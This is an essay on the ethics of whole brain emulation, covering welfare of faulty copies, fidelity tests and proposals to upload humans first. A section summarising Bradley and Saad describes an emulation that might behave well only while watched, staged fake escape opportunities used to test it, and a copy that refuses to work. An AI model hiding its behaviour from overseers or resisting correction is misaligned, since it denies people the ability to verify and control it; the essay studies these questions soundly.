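A survey of microscopes and simulation software doesn't have to settle what consciousness is, and openly leaving the subject out is better than treating it carelessly. But some of the report's technical advice has consequences for welfare. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a "detail-first" strategy, in which researchers gather complete data on worms, zebrafish larvae and fruit flies, and use them to find out which biological details a faithful emulation needs. The obvious way to test whether a detail matters is to leave it out and see what goes wrong. Ten such details, each present or absent, give $2^{10}$, or 1,024, versions of the model, and all but one lack something.

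The strategy would therefore deliberately produce faulty emulations of animals whose capacity to suffer is mostly in doubt, although the case is stronger for zebrafish, which are vertebrates. It could also spare later animals, because a team that already knew which details were essential would need fewer failed attempts at emulating a mouse. Someone who cares about the welfare of emulations could well support this order of work, provided that the fly and fish models got some protection. The report gives only scientific and financial reasons for it.

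Zanichelli and colleagues also suggest that start-ups and focused research organisations, which are built around a single large engineering goal, may suit the work better than university laboratories. Universities usually have committees that review experiments on animals and people. Few of these committees have considered an emulation, but they could begin to, whereas a start-up working only with software might have no review committee at all.

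### How aligning an emulation could wrong it

The most sustained argument that safety and welfare conflict came from the philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025). In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, they argue that developers who try to avoid creating AI systems that threaten humanity tend to end up mistreating AI systems that deserve moral consideration. They developed the paper partly through a 2025 workshop on the ethics and philosophy of brain emulation at the Mimir Center, the kind of meeting Sandberg had called for in Berkeley.

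Bradley and Saad's *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* describes an imaginary emulation, Emma, who is created for much the same reason that Foresight Institute gave for reviving the field. In the scenario, AI systems cause a series of catastrophes in the 2030s and governments ban more advanced ones. By 2080 a company called OpenMind has turned to emulation, which the ban doesn't cover, and has already emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys. Many people feel reassured because humans have mostly succeeded in raising human brains to share human values. But OpenMind still has to test and correct Emma before it can sell her services, and Bradley and Saad identify ten ways in which this plausibly wrongs her. Of these, suffering, deception and destruction matter most for early emulations.

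OpenMind makes Emma suffer partly to train her. When she has thoughts it considers dangerous, it repeatedly induces stress, anxiety or fear until she stops having them. It also puts her through betrayal, bereavement and social exclusion to check that her values survive. The company could watch for brain states that accompany pain in humans and prevent them, but for much of her training Emma is in states no human brain has ever been in, so nobody would know what to watch for. Disabling her capacity for pain might leave her less able to function. Bradley and Saad add that the company has a commercial reason to prevent the appearance of suffering, which is different from a reason to prevent suffering itself.

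The tests require deception because an emulation that knows it is being watched can behave well until its release. To find out what Emma would do if she were free, OpenMind has to make her believe that she has escaped. It stages false opportunities for her to copy herself or attack her enemies, erases her memory of them, changes her and tries again. Even after her release, it would be safer if she could never be certain that she wasn't in another test.

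OpenMind also deletes many versions of Emma. Self-defence is a weak justification for this, because the earliest versions are too incoherent to threaten anyone, and any danger from the later ones exists only because the company created them. Keeping backups would help less than Sandberg's idea of partial death suggests, because, as Bradley and Saad point out, somebody would have to decide which versions to save and make sure that nobody destroyed the backups later.

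Advocates of emulation can reply that Emma is a blend of thousands of brains and needs years of correction, whereas the strategy discussed in Oxfordshire and Berkeley depends on copies that already have human values. If emulations were aligned by default, no one would need to frighten or brainwash them, and much of the argument would no longer apply.

The reply addresses suffering and brainwashing better than it addresses deception. Developers would still want to know whether a particular copy had come out right, especially if they planned to give it power, and they would have to test it without its knowledge. A volunteer could agree to this before the scan, much as people in psychology experiments sometimes agree to let researchers mislead them. That consent might make a few weeks of tests acceptable, but it would hardly cover a process on OpenMind's scale, and it does nothing for copies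 so damaged that they no longer share the volunteer's wishes. Early emulations are also the least likely to be aligned by default and the most likely to need correction.

Doubts about whether software can feel don't remove the problem either. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to give Emma at least a 50 percent chance of being conscious and having moral interests. They think it unreasonable, on present evidence, to go below 1 percent for interests comparable to a human's. In the last stage of testing alone, copies of Emma live through about ten billion subjective years. At 1 percent, the expected total is

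$$0.01 \times 10^{10} = 10^{8}$$

or 100 million years of a human-like existence under these conditions, equal to more than a million human lifetimes. The ten billion is a stipulation in a story, and most of those years may not be painful. Still, a real programme could be a thousand times smaller and leave an expected 100,000 years to justify.

Bradley and Saad do not claim that an emulation cannot be aligned ethically, but they want developers to delay such systems until they have solved these problems. They see an advantage in starting with emulations because useful ones are not imminent, so nobody yet has much to gain by ignoring their interests, whereas companies that sell language models may. They credit the 2023 workshop report as one of the few discussions of AI safety to mention the subject, though they describe most such mentions as brief.

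### The objection that partial emulations speed up dangerous AI

People who worry about AI safety have objected to emulation for a reason unrelated to suffering. To copy a brain, researchers must learn a great deal about how brains produce intelligence, and AI companies could use that knowledge long before anyone has a complete copy. Foresight Institute raised this possibility in the opening pages of its 2023 report and noted that people disagreed about it.

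*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an online essay that discusses the 2025 survey, presents the objection at length. Its author thinks a true human emulation would be very helpful, because an emulated person could become more intelligent and find a way to protect humanity from AGI. The author objects to partial emulations, which reproduce some of what makes human brains powerful without reproducing a whole human, and counts even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron as one. The author writes that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be great, but that solving between 5 and 95 percent of them would be "quite bad", and that most projects that make progress will end up in that range.

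Machine learning makes the objection stronger. When researchers lack data on some part of the brain, they can train a network to fill the gap by rewarding whatever makes the whole model perform well. The network may find a solution that performs well but doesn't work the way a human brain does. In one hypothetical case, a copy behaves just like a person for 30 seconds, then slowly diverges as its artificial learning rules take over. The copy would no longer have human values by default, and it would show AI companies how to combine pieces of a brain with their own methods.

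In the discussion under the essay, one commenter proposed starting with fruit flies and moving through mice to small primates, because an emulated mouse won't turn into a superintelligence. The author replied that someone else could take the mouse's cortex, enlarge it and train it. Another commenter, who largely agreed with the essay, defended mapping connectomes. This commenter argued that thousands of papers have already studied the cortex, so a full map would reveal little more about how it learns, but it might reveal much more about the innate drives behind loneliness and compassion, which are useful for alignment.

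The size of the effect is uncertain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by only about a day. Other brain research has far richer backers than emulation does. The Astera Institute plans to spend more than $600 million over ten years on how the brain produces consciousness and intelligence, according to *Digital minds in 2025*. If AI companies learn something decisive from neuroscience, it may well come from a project that does not aim at emulation.

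The same estimate is that the $100 million would reduce existential risk by about three in a million, and only because emulations might be very valuable if the world agreed to stop developing AI for a while. That is still about 24,000 lives saved on average, but the estimate leaves out the moral status of emulations, and the benefit depends on emulating humans. The memo says it is quite possible that uploading a person would produce someone "effectively drunk or insane", and that training a cheaper model to imitate an emulation might require running the emulated person through years of experience just to generate data.

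Among people who want emulation for AI safety, the fear of speeding up AI clearly gets more attention than the welfare objection. It didn't exactly displace that objection, because welfare never had a secure place in the technical literature. The 2008 roadmap had already postponed it. The Berkeley table lists help to AGI developers as a risk of high-fidelity emulation but doesn't list suffering. The essay on net harm argues that partial emulations are dangerous because of what other people could do with them, and its argument doesn't include what the emulations might feel. The welfare objection meanwhile received its most careful treatment in philosophical work by Long and by Bradley and Saad.

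The two objections are about the same partial emulations, and someone who accepts both has more reason to oppose making them, but they call for different safeguards. People who fear that AI companies will take the results want the research kept secret, and Thiergart had already stressed confidentiality in 2023. Protecting welfare requires that outsiders can see what a laboratory is doing. Inspectors can't check an emulated mouse they don't know exists, and Chomanski's proposal to let people sue on behalf of abused emulations would fail for the same reason. A secret project to copy a human brain in time to protect humanity from AGI would be under especially strong pressure to keep running its failed copies, with little outside scrutiny.

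## Proposals to go straight to an accurate human emulation

A team that wanted to avoid making thousands of faulty animal minds could skip animals, put all its effort into scanning one human brain very well, and run nothing until it expected the copy to be accurate. Several people have proposed something close to this, mainly because they wanted human uploads soon. Hardly anyone has argued for it as a way to reduce suffering, although there is a reasonable argument that it would.

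### Dalrymple's plan

David Dalrymple (known online as davidad), who had earlier led a project to study the nervous system of *C. elegans*, presented the most concrete plan at the 2023 workshop in Oxfordshire. In *Rethinking Uploading Given 10-year AI Timelines* (2023), he looked for a route to human uploads fast enough to matter if advanced AI arrived within about ten years. He thought it might work before 2040 with unlimited funding. *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* (2023), an online discussion between Dalrymple, Sandberg, Thiergart and the LessWrong user jacobjacob, adds that uploaded alignment researchers could work faster than biological ones. None of the participants presents the plan as kinder to animals or to emulations.

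Dalrymple argues that a scan has to capture the brain's synapses and membranes. People react quickly, so single neurons must respond more quickly still, and in that time chemicals can diffuse only across the tiny gap at a synapse. All other fast signalling must be electrical, and voltage differences exist only across membranes. The scan must record the proteins in the membranes as well as their shape, because these proteins determine how a cell responds, and Dalrymple thinks that at least dozens of kinds matter. He would expand the preserved tissue to 11 times its size in each direction, label the proteins with fluorescent tags, and image the tissue with microscopes that light up one thin sheet at a time.

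The swollen brain would fill about 1.9 cubic metres. One microscope covers about $10^{-14}$ cubic metres a second, and ten years is about $3 \times 10^8$ seconds, so the number of microscopes needed is

$$\frac{1.9}{10^{-14} \times 3 \times 10^{8}} \approx 600{,}000$$

At $200,000 each, they would cost about $120 billion. Imaging with X-rays from particle accelerators might cost $3 billion, but X-rays can't distinguish many labels, so this would work only if modellers could infer the proteins from the shapes of cells and synapses.

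Dalrymple would test the method without emulating a whole animal, using slices of human brain and organoids grown from human cells. An organoid can be small enough for researchers to record all of it while it is alive. They would then slice and scan it, build a model from the scan, and check whether the model reproduced the recorded activity. But an organoid has no behaviour to check, whereas researchers could teach a worm where to forage and see whether its upload remembered. Thiergart also warned that some important processes may exist only in a whole brain.

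The plan still includes some work on animals. When jacobjacob asked Dalrymple how he would begin to spend $1 billion, he listed ten projects, one of which was to finish uploading *C. elegans*. The list doesn't include a fly or a mouse.

Dalrymple wrote in the comments that even a successful upload, made by any process he knew of, would probably be unable to learn or form memories. In the discussion, jacobjacob compares this to the patient H.M., who lost the ability to form new memories after brain surgery. H.M. could still learn new movements, but a copy with frozen synapses could not. Such an upload could report pain but would soon forget the report, and it might repeatedly discover that it was a copy. By the time of his comment, Dalrymple had stopped pursuing uploading, partly because he didn't think it would save the world.

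### Preserving people now and copying them later

Aurelia Song of the brain preservation company Nectome was more optimistic about cost. Foresight Institute reports that Song told the Oxfordshire workshop a human upload might be possible within five years, and that scanning every synapse in a human brain could take a year and cost less than $100 million. Song nevertheless stressed the importance of experimenting on simpler brains first. Song also wanted a "fully differentiable pipeline", meaning software that can trace an error in the result back through every step and adjust each one. Such software improves by making errors and correcting them, so it needs trial runs.

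In a 2026 essay, Song separates preserving people from reviving them. Nectome's preservation method floods the blood vessels with glutaraldehyde, a chemical that locks proteins in place within about a minute. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until their brain activity stops, and these patients keep their memories, so Song concludes that preserving the brain's structure is enough to preserve the person. Song compares preserving people now to the work of a San Diego zoo that began freezing animal cells in 1975, decades before anyone had much use for them.

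Song aims to save people who would otherwise die, and the essay doesn't discuss the suffering of early emulations. Preservation could still reduce that suffering, because a dying person who can wait doesn't need to volunteer for the first crude attempt. However, nobody can ask a preserved person whether the method that eventually becomes available is acceptable. One reader of the essay worried that after a long wait, a copyable version of their mind would belong to people who didn't know them and might not like them.

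Song's standard for a good result also leaves out suffering. Two versions of a person count as the same unless others can reliably tell them apart by differences in behaviour that last more than 24 hours. This is a sensible test of whether preservation has kept someone's memories and character, but an emulation that spent its first hour in agony and then recovered would also pass.

### The welfare argument for starting with a human

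The idea that starting with humans might be kinder appears mostly in forum comments. One LessWrong commenter thought an experiment on a copied cat harder to justify than one on a copy of the experimenter, who can consent. Another commenter, in the older thread *How good an emulation is required?*, preferred to keep a biological body until emulations were almost free of glitches, and saw no reason to rush. Supporters could add that a human copy can say when it is in distress, that people already sympathise with humans and protect them by law, and that skipping animals would mean making fewer faulty minds.

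Consent given before the scan may not cover a copy too damaged to share the volunteer's wishes. It still has some value, because a human volunteer, unlike a mouse, can leave instructions, as patients do for end-of-life care. The volunteer might ask the team to pause the copy if it seemed terrified for more than a few minutes, or to keep it running as long as it recognised its family.

Reports of distress would be very useful because an emulated person could say what hurt, when it began and whether the latest change to the model had helped. This might prevent many failed attempts. The reports would be less reliable if the fault affected the person's judgement. One commenter in the same thread feared that glitches might make an emulation gullible enough to give away its money or modify its own code. Such an emulation might also say it felt fine because the researchers seemed to hope so.

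The law protects the volunteer until the scan, but afterwards a court would probably regard the volunteer as dead and the emulation as a set of files. Existing law might protect an emulated human no more than an emulated mouse, at least until somebody brought a case. Public sympathy would probably help more than the law, since people would find it hard to ignore a copy that begged them to stop.

Computing power would also limit the number of human copies at first, because a human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's. A commenter on Dalrymple's plan estimated that all the world's computers could run fewer than 10,000 humans using simple spiking neurons, and at most one at the next level of detail. The world has more computers now, but a team with one very expensive human emulation still could not quickly run a million versions of it.

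Whether this route causes less harm depends on how many human failures the animal work would have prevented. Let $A$ be the number of faulty animal runs that a team avoids by starting with a human, and $E$ the number of extra faulty human runs it causes because it has had less practice. Let $w$ be the expected harm of a faulty animal run as a fraction of the harm of a faulty human one. Skipping animals is better only if

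$$E < wA$$

Suppose that starting with a human emulation avoids 100,000 faulty mouse runs, each a thousandth as bad as a faulty human run. Doing so reduces total harm if it causes fewer than 100 extra faulty human runs. If an animal feels nothing, there is no welfare reason to skip emulating it. The argument therefore supports skipping mice and monkeys much more strongly than skipping worms, and for flies it depends on whether they feel.

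### Choosing the first person

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, give the most detailed account of who should be uploaded first. They assume the emulation will be indistinguishable from the original and will then become superintelligent, so they compare the choice to deciding "what sort of god we would like to have for ourselves". They mainly want to protect humanity from the upload.

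Feygin and colleagues would accept volunteers from any country between the ages of 21 and 65. The lower limit is meant to ensure a mature decision, and the upper one comes from an age limit for pilots. Candidates should be content with their lives, kind to others, aware of their own feelings and able to describe them, and motivated more by benevolence and concern for people in general than by power. Feygin and colleagues would exclude people with brain injuries, dementia or certain psychiatric disorders, people convicted of violent crimes, and the researchers and their families, who might feel pressure to volunteer. Ideally, the first upload would be an experienced AI researcher, or a team of AI safety researchers uploaded together so that they could restrain one another.

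Selection would have three stages. Applicants would first read about the risks and write a short essay, then complete a deliberately tedious set of personality tests. Finalists would then live with one another and the research team for as long as the project could afford. The researchers would see how the candidates normally behave, and anyone with doubts would have time to leave.

Although the criteria are meant to protect humanity, some would also help the copy. A calm person who describes feelings well would be better able to explain what had gone wrong. But a faulty scan may not preserve that calm, especially if it leaves out the chemistry that regulates mood. The paper's section on potential suffering is mostly about the volunteers' loss of privacy, since the emulation would hold all their secrets, and the harm a malevolent emulation might do. Because Feygin and colleagues assume an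 accurate copy, they do not consider what a damaged one would feel.

They do raise two problems that would affect it. A volunteer might regret the decision, but ethical rules might forbid anyone to switch the emulation off. The emulation might also refuse to work, and they ask whether a contract signed only by the original person could bind it. They think the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement of ethics for medical research, covers uploading and arguably covers later research on the emulation, as identifiable human data. The Declaration allows volunteers to withdraw from research, so an emulation that wanted to stop would have a strong claim to do so.

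The people best suited to go first may have the least reason to agree. Suppose the scan destroys the brain and yields either a good copy, with probability $p$, or a damaged one. If $G$ is the value of life as a good copy, $B$ how bad a damaged life would be, and $L$ the value of the biological life that the volunteer gives up, volunteering is reasonable only if

$$pG > (1-p)B + L$$

For someone with a week to live, $L$ is close to zero. A healthy 40-year-old who expects no more from life as a copy than from ordinary life cannot gain at any value of $p$. A commenter in *How good an emulation is required?* accordingly expected old and sick people to be a large share of the first to try emulation. The criteria would exclude many of these people, but the criteria make more sense if the volunteer survives the scan, as Feygin and colleagues often seem to assume.

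A commenter on Dalrymple's plan expected any volunteer to be unusual and possibly a dangerous fanatic. The commenter wrote that astronauts can come home and that any who die do so quickly, whereas an upload volunteer's body would certainly die and the uploaded mind would probably be degraded and in poor surroundings. Others replied that sane people have gone to war and climbed deadly mountains for causes or goals they cared about. That is true, but few of them risked a bad existence that might last indefinitely.

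### The case for starting with insects

*The case for emulating insect brains* (Collins, 2018) proposes emulating insects first, instead of going straight to humans. Logan Collins thought an accurate virtual insect was achievable within 20 years and would persuade funders that emulating larger brains was realistic. He estimated that a virtual fruit fly would need less than $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second, about a hundredth of what the fastest supercomputer of the time could do. Most of the paper is about the benefits to neuroscience, medicine and robotics.

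Collins ends with an ethical argument. He thinks an emulated insect "may very well exhibit some form of consciousness", which would give researchers an early chance to develop the rules they would need for handling emulated minds before anyone emulated a human. He warns that people could easily dismiss a human emulation as not really human and subject it to experiments that made it suffer. His warning also weakens the hope that sympathy would protect a human emulation, particularly one too damaged to speak well.

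Collins uses integrated information theory to support the possibility of insect consciousness in software, though functionalism would have supported him better. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, and Collins takes it to favour the view that any system with the same information processing has the same experiences. But Giulio Tononi, who created the theory, and Christof Koch, its best-known advocate, argue that consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware, so a digital computer would not be conscious even if it simulated a whole human brain.

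Collins's practical point doesn't depend on the theory. A laboratory could use fly models to learn how to log running time, pause a model automatically and decide who may copy it, and mistakes would probably do little harm. But since hardly any rules protect living flies, a team could also spend years running and deleting fly models without thinking about welfare, then treat mouse models the same way. Collins doesn't say what the rules should contain or who should write them.

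### Whether a first attempt could be accurate

Any plan to run only an accurate copy has to explain how the team would know it was accurate. A commenter in *How good an emulation is required?* pointed out that assessing accuracy means running the emulation. If modellers begin their usual trial and error with a human, the emulation they understand least would be a person, and on Sandberg's view they might have to care for that person indefinitely.

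*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* contains the best argument for expecting a good copy on the first run. A network trained to imitate recordings can only extrapolate to new situations, but a complete enough scan would let modellers work out the brain's behaviour from its causes. If they could measure every important quantity, they would have nothing left to adjust. This requires a scan that leaves out nothing important and a reliable way to turn a static image of a brain into a running model.

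A commenter on the discussion gave a reason to doubt that anyone knows which details of a neuron matter. *C. elegans* remembers the temperature it prefers partly through changes in signalling proteins inside a neuron. These changes take hours and seem to involve neither synapses nor membrane proteins, so Dalrymple's argument from fast reactions would have excluded them. The commenter would finish emulating the worm before trying anything larger. A team that skipped the worm might discover a similar omission in a human emulation.

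Another answer, from the older thread, is that slightly faulty copies may hardly exist. On this view, small errors either grow so fast that the copy stops resembling a mind within minutes, or the brain's own feedback corrects them and the copy is as good as the original. A simple model shows what this assumes. Let $e_t$ be the error at step $t$, let the model add a new error $\varepsilon$ at each step, and let feedback multiply the old error by $a$:

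$$e_{t+1} = a e_t + \varepsilon$$

If $a$ is greater than 1, the error grows without limit. If $a$ is between 0 and 1, the error settles at $\varepsilon/(1-a)$, which is stable but not zero. With $a = 0.9$, the lasting error is ten times the error added at each step. A brain can be stable and still work badly, as in long-term depression or chronic pain. An upload could likewise be stable but unable to form memories. So there is probably a range of copies that are accurate enough to have feelings but have faults that make them suffer.

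Repairing a flawed emulation might be very difficult. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), Steven Byrnes would like to believe that people could upload a brain before understanding it, but doubts that they could. He imagines a program that perfectly simulates a clever and kind adult but that nobody can interpret. People could run many copies of it, but random changes would mostly break it. If the program were slightly wrong, its makers would have created a suffering person and would not know what to change.

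Some tests need no mind. Sandberg proposed a "neural pretty-printer", which would take an artificial network that does a known calculation, disguise it as brain tissue and produce fake scans of it. A team could then check whether its software recovered the calculation. Together with tests on organoids, this could find many mistakes in scanning and tracing, but an organoid would not reveal faults that depend on the whole brain. A commenter on Dalrymple's plan noted that people can lose much more than 1 percent of their neurons without noticing if the losses are spread out, but that losing 1 percent in one place could destroy the thalamus, a hub deep in the brain, and leave the brain looking dead.

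Animal emulations would improve the odds, but they wouldn't expose every fault, because testing on mice can't reveal whether a method damages language or a person's sense of who they are. Suppose 20 faults could each make a human copy suffer, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of being present. The chance that the first copy has none of them is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12 percent. If work on animals had already removed 15 of them, the chance would be $0.9^{5}$, or about 59 percent.

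A team could compromise by emulating worms and perhaps flies, testing its methods on human organoids, and then going straight to a human. This plan would be close to Dalrymple's list of projects and would spare the animals most likely to suffer. But because it would skip the animals whose brains are most like ours, faults in emulating the cortex or the chemistry of mammalian pain would first appear in an emulated person.

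## Accuracy tests as a safeguard against faulty emulations

A team emulating any species has to decide how accurate the copy must be and then check whether it meets that standard. The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes emulation, wants to use tests for both. Linssen and Koene (2025) make the foundation's fullest case for this in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*. They assume that emulation will one day work and ask how its makers should choose among the many possible versions.

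### How much detail to include

Nobody can copy all of a brain's biology. Every variable in a model needs data to set its value, memory to store it and computing time to update it, and the difficulty of fitting the variables to one another grows much faster than their number. The 2008 roadmap describes eleven levels of detail, from tracking single molecules to describing a whole population of neurons with one equation. Linssen and Koene find the cellular level plausible at first sight, but they don't think anyone knows which processes inside the cell a model can omit. A few biological details may be worth leaving out on purpose, such as the limits blood supply places on oxygen.

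Geneticists have linked hundreds of gene variants, each with a tiny effect, to intelligence test scores. Linssen and Koene expect that small simplifications in an emulation could also combine to have large effects. If tracing software misses some synapses, an emulated person might lose memories.

Some faults come from how the computer runs the model, not from the scan. The software advances the model in small time steps, and halving the step roughly doubles the computation required. If the step is too large, the model's neurons start to fire in synchrony when real ones would not. Excessive synchrony is also a feature of epileptic seizures, so using a larger step to save computation could matter a good deal to an emulation if it can feel anything.

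### The proposed tests

Linssen and Koene measure fidelity by how closely an emulation's results match those of the original on a large set of tests. Some tests compare brain activity, including how often neurons fire, which ones fire together and how the network responds to a stimulus. Others come from psychology, such as the N-back task, in which a person watches a series of letters and responds whenever the current one matches the one shown a set number of places earlier. The tests also include mazes, card sorting, language tests and questions about memories that only the original person would have. The emulation should match the original's score, whether high or low, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too.

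A team can use the same tests to decide which details to leave out as it looks for the most accurate model its computing resources allow. Modellers often divide each neuron into thousands of electrical compartments. If a version with a hundred compartments does equally well on the tests, the team can use that version, which needs less computation. If the results get worse, it puts the detail back.

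Researchers have not agreed on a set of tests or a passing score. Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive set "necessary, but not sufficient". Zanichelli and colleagues also doubt that one benchmark could define success. They would combine predictions of neural activity with tests of behaviour in a body and experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off.

A model can score well on a task and still get individual cells wrong. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) cites an earlier study that trained many models of the fly's visual system. Two groups of these models had almost identical average errors on the task, 5.297 and 5.316, but one type of motion-sensing cell preferred opposite directions in the two groups. At least one group must have had that cell wrong, which the task score did not reveal.

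### Practising on circuits with known answers

With a real brain, nobody knows the correct model in advance, so a team can't tell exactly where its own went wrong. Rao reports that at the 2024 workshop in Berkeley, Koene called the step from connectome to running model the "translation challenge" and proposed practising it on artificial data, much as Sandberg's "neural pretty-printer" would allow. The foundation is turning this idea into a contest, described in *The Brain Emulation Challenge*. It hopes the contest will do for emulation what ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures, did for computer vision.

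The newsletter *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) explains the procedure. The foundation's software grows virtual neurons with realistic branches, then selects and tunes their synapses until the circuit performs some function, such as recalling a pattern. It then generates the data a laboratory would collect from such tissue, including electron microscope images and electrode recordings with realistic noise. Entrants receive only these data and must send back a working model, which the foundation compares with the original circuit.

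Rao reports that Koene has condensed the success criteria for emulation to eight. The most important criterion in the contest is whether the model performs the hidden function. Entrants also learn how closely their neurons' activity follows the original's and which changes would make their wiring identical to the original's. A team that keeps mistaking inhibitory synapses for excitatory ones should find out in the contest, before it runs a model of any animal's brain.

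The foundation has not yet released the data for the contest's first level, and it describes the measures in *BrainGenix-EVM*, its scoring software, as goals. The first level will also be very simple. According to *Challenge Level 1*, the tissue will contain a small number of neurons of only two types, with no glia or blood vessels and at most one synapse between any two cells.

Liu's test of a statistical method shows how useful known answers can be. To argue that a fly's wiring suits a task, researchers often compare a model that has the real wiring with one that has shuffled wiring. They usually tune the unmeasured parameters until the real wiring works, then use the same values for the shuffled version. Liu generated artificial scores in which the real wiring was worse by 0.015 on average, but this method made the real wiring look better by 0.028. Fly data alone could not have exposed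 the error, because nobody knows the true difference in a fly.

Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. The artificial circuits are based on guesses about how neurons represent information, and in *Meaningful operations in core neuronal circuits* the foundation admits that some of these guesses are almost certainly wrong. It suggests treating the data as if they came from a newly discovered species. A method that fails on this species probably shouldn't be used on a mouse, but one that succeeds could still fail on the mouse.

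### An example with seven neurons

One of the foundation's practice circuits has five principal neurons, which excite other cells, and two interneurons, which inhibit them. The output neuron fires if exactly one of the two input neurons fires, and stays silent if both do. The wiring and numbers below are invented, but they produce this behaviour.

Input A excites relay C, input B excites relay D, and either relay can make the output neuron fire. A also drives an interneuron that inhibits D, while B drives one that inhibits C. A neuron fires when its total input reaches 1. Each excitatory connection has a strength of 1.2 and each inhibitory one a strength of $w$, and excitation and inhibition arrive at the same time. When both inputs fire, each relay receives

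$$1.2 - w$$

The relays must stay silent in this case, so $w$ has to be greater than 0.2. In the original circuit it is 1.

Suppose two teams trace the wiring perfectly but underestimate the inhibition. Each copy is tested on all four possible inputs (neither, A, B or both), so it can give up to four correct answers. The last column shows the results when both relays receive an extra 0.15 of excitation from elsewhere.

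| Circuit | Inhibition $w$ | Input to each relay when A and B fire | Correct answers | Correct with extra excitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 |
| First copy | 0.1 | 1.1 | 3 | 3 |
| Second copy | 0.3 | 0.9 | 4 | 3 |

Comparing the wiring would show no fault in either copy. The first copy fails the behavioural test, but the second passes, even though its inhibition is less than a third as strong as it should be. Comparing every spike in the ordinary test wouldn't reveal the fault, because the second copy's relays are silent whenever the original's are. Testers would have to measure the voltage inside the relays or put the circuit under more strain. A pain circuit with weak inhibition could pass in the same way and malfunction only when something hurt.

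### Whether the tests would reveal distress

The tests that Linssen and Koene describe include questionnaires about mystical experiences but none about pain or depression. People who are depressed or in pain often find it hard to concentrate, so an emulation in that state might do badly on the N-back memory task. But many people in pain still do well on memory tests. Asking the emulation how it feels would be more informative, and a team could easily add the standard pain and mood questionnaires, though none of these methods would work for a mouse.

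Fidelity tests measure differences from the original, so they can detect suffering only if the copying caused it. A perfect copy of a person with chronic pain will have chronic pain too, yet it will get a perfect score.

Comparing brain activity is more promising, especially for animals. The foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* criticises Eon Systems for judging its virtual fly by outward performance. It says that an emulation's internal activity must match the animal's even when the animal isn't doing a task. It also names emotional valence, how good or bad a state feels, as something to care about. A team could record the pain-related regions of a resting mouse and check that the same regions were equally quiet in the copy. Checking how those regions respond to injury would be harder to justify, because it would mean hurting the mouse and then doing the equivalent to the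 copy.

Tuning an emulation to pass tests of behaviour can make it do worse on tests of brain activity. Liu modelled the mushroom body, the part of a fly's brain that learns about smells. The model could not learn with the mix of active cells that imaging studies suggest, but it learned well with other mixes. Tuning it for its memory score would therefore make its activity less like the fly's. Tuning an emulated mouse in the same way might produce an animal that remembered its maze perfectly while its brain was in a state that never occurs in a healthy mouse.

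### Testing without running a whole brain

Almost all of these tests require running the copy whose condition is in doubt. A team comparing every combination of four time steps, three levels of numerical precision and three levels of detail within neurons would have 36 versions to test. If testing each version took two hours, the versions would run for 72 hours in total, and the team would then discard all but one. In *From Structure to Self* (2025), Koene lists discarding imperfect emulations among the field's ethical issues and notes that judging whether a method causes harm or suffering depends on one's philosophy of mind.

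The team could reduce the running time by putting the shortest tests first. If ten seconds of resting activity ruled out 34 of the 36 versions, the total would fall from 72 hours to about four. This order also makes sense for welfare, because nobody should keep running a copy with abnormal activity at rest.

Tests on isolated circuits avoid most of the problem. The foundation's theory of consciousness, set out in *Carboncopies Connect*, is that a subjective point of view arises once a system has a model of the world, a model of itself within it, and a way of relating everything else to itself. A circuit of seven neurons that compares two inputs has none of these, and on most other theories it is also very unlikely to feel anything.

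But teams can practise only on what the artificial tissue contains. The first level leaves out glia and most of the brain's chemistry, so teams can't use it to learn to recover the brain's natural painkillers from a scan. The foundation's planned components include circuits for memory, vision and rhythm, but none for pain or its relief. The foundation could add a small pain circuit, in which an injury signal passes through a relay that other neurons can quieten, and score entrants on whether they recover the connections that quieten it. This would test for one of the faults critics fear most, and the circuit would be too small to raise much concern about suffering.

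Faults that appear only in a whole brain would remain. The foundation also plans to make its artificial tissue larger and more realistic at each level. If it eventually built an artificial brain that had a model of itself, the foundation's own theory would imply that the test material might need protection.

### Moral status and liability

Linssen and Koene write that there is no agreement on which mental capacity gives an emulation moral status. They consider designing tests for such capacities a grave responsibility if the results will decide how people treat a being. They think that if emulated people had the same status as anyone else, one who was suffering could ask the company running the emulation to end it and destroy the backups, much as some patients ask for euthanasia. Companies and governments might disagree about whether to allow this.

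They also want clear liability for defects that arise during uploading, and for damage caused by running someone for a long time at too low a fidelity. If a person took fidelity tests before the scan, a court could see that the copy had lost much of its working memory without having to decide whether it was suffering. Chomanski's proposed lawsuits over abused emulations would require that decision.

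Linssen and Koene expect companies to sell emulations of different quality. People who could afford only the cheapest might end up mentally or physically impaired and prone to mental disorders, including some that don't exist in nature. A legal minimum for fidelity, which Linssen and Koene compare to a human right, would protect these customers. It would do less for the prototypes, because a company has to build and run emulations below the minimum before it can build one that meets it.

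### Whether accuracy makes suffering more or less likely

If copies of intermediate accuracy are the most likely to suffer, it matters where the risk peaks. Let $a$ be a copy's accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the chance that it feels is $a^k$, where a larger $k$ means that feeling requires finer detail, and the chance that a feeling copy is in distress is $1-a$. The risk of suffering is then

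$$R(a) = a^k(1-a)$$

which is highest at $a = k/(k+1)$. If $k = 1$, the risk is 16 percent at an accuracy of 0.2, 25 percent at 0.5 and 9 percent at 0.9. Improving a crude model therefore raises the risk, while improving a good one lowers it. These formulas are only illustrative, and they assume that the original was not suffering.

The value of $k$ depends on what consciousness requires. On the foundation's theory, a fairly crude copy might feel something if it kept the brain's models of the world and itself, which suggests a low $k$. If $k$ is a quarter, the risk peaks at an accuracy of 0.2, and nearly all later improvements make the copy safer. If feeling depends on fine biological detail and $k$ is 4, the risk peaks at 0.8, and decades of improvements could make a team's emulations more likely to suffer.

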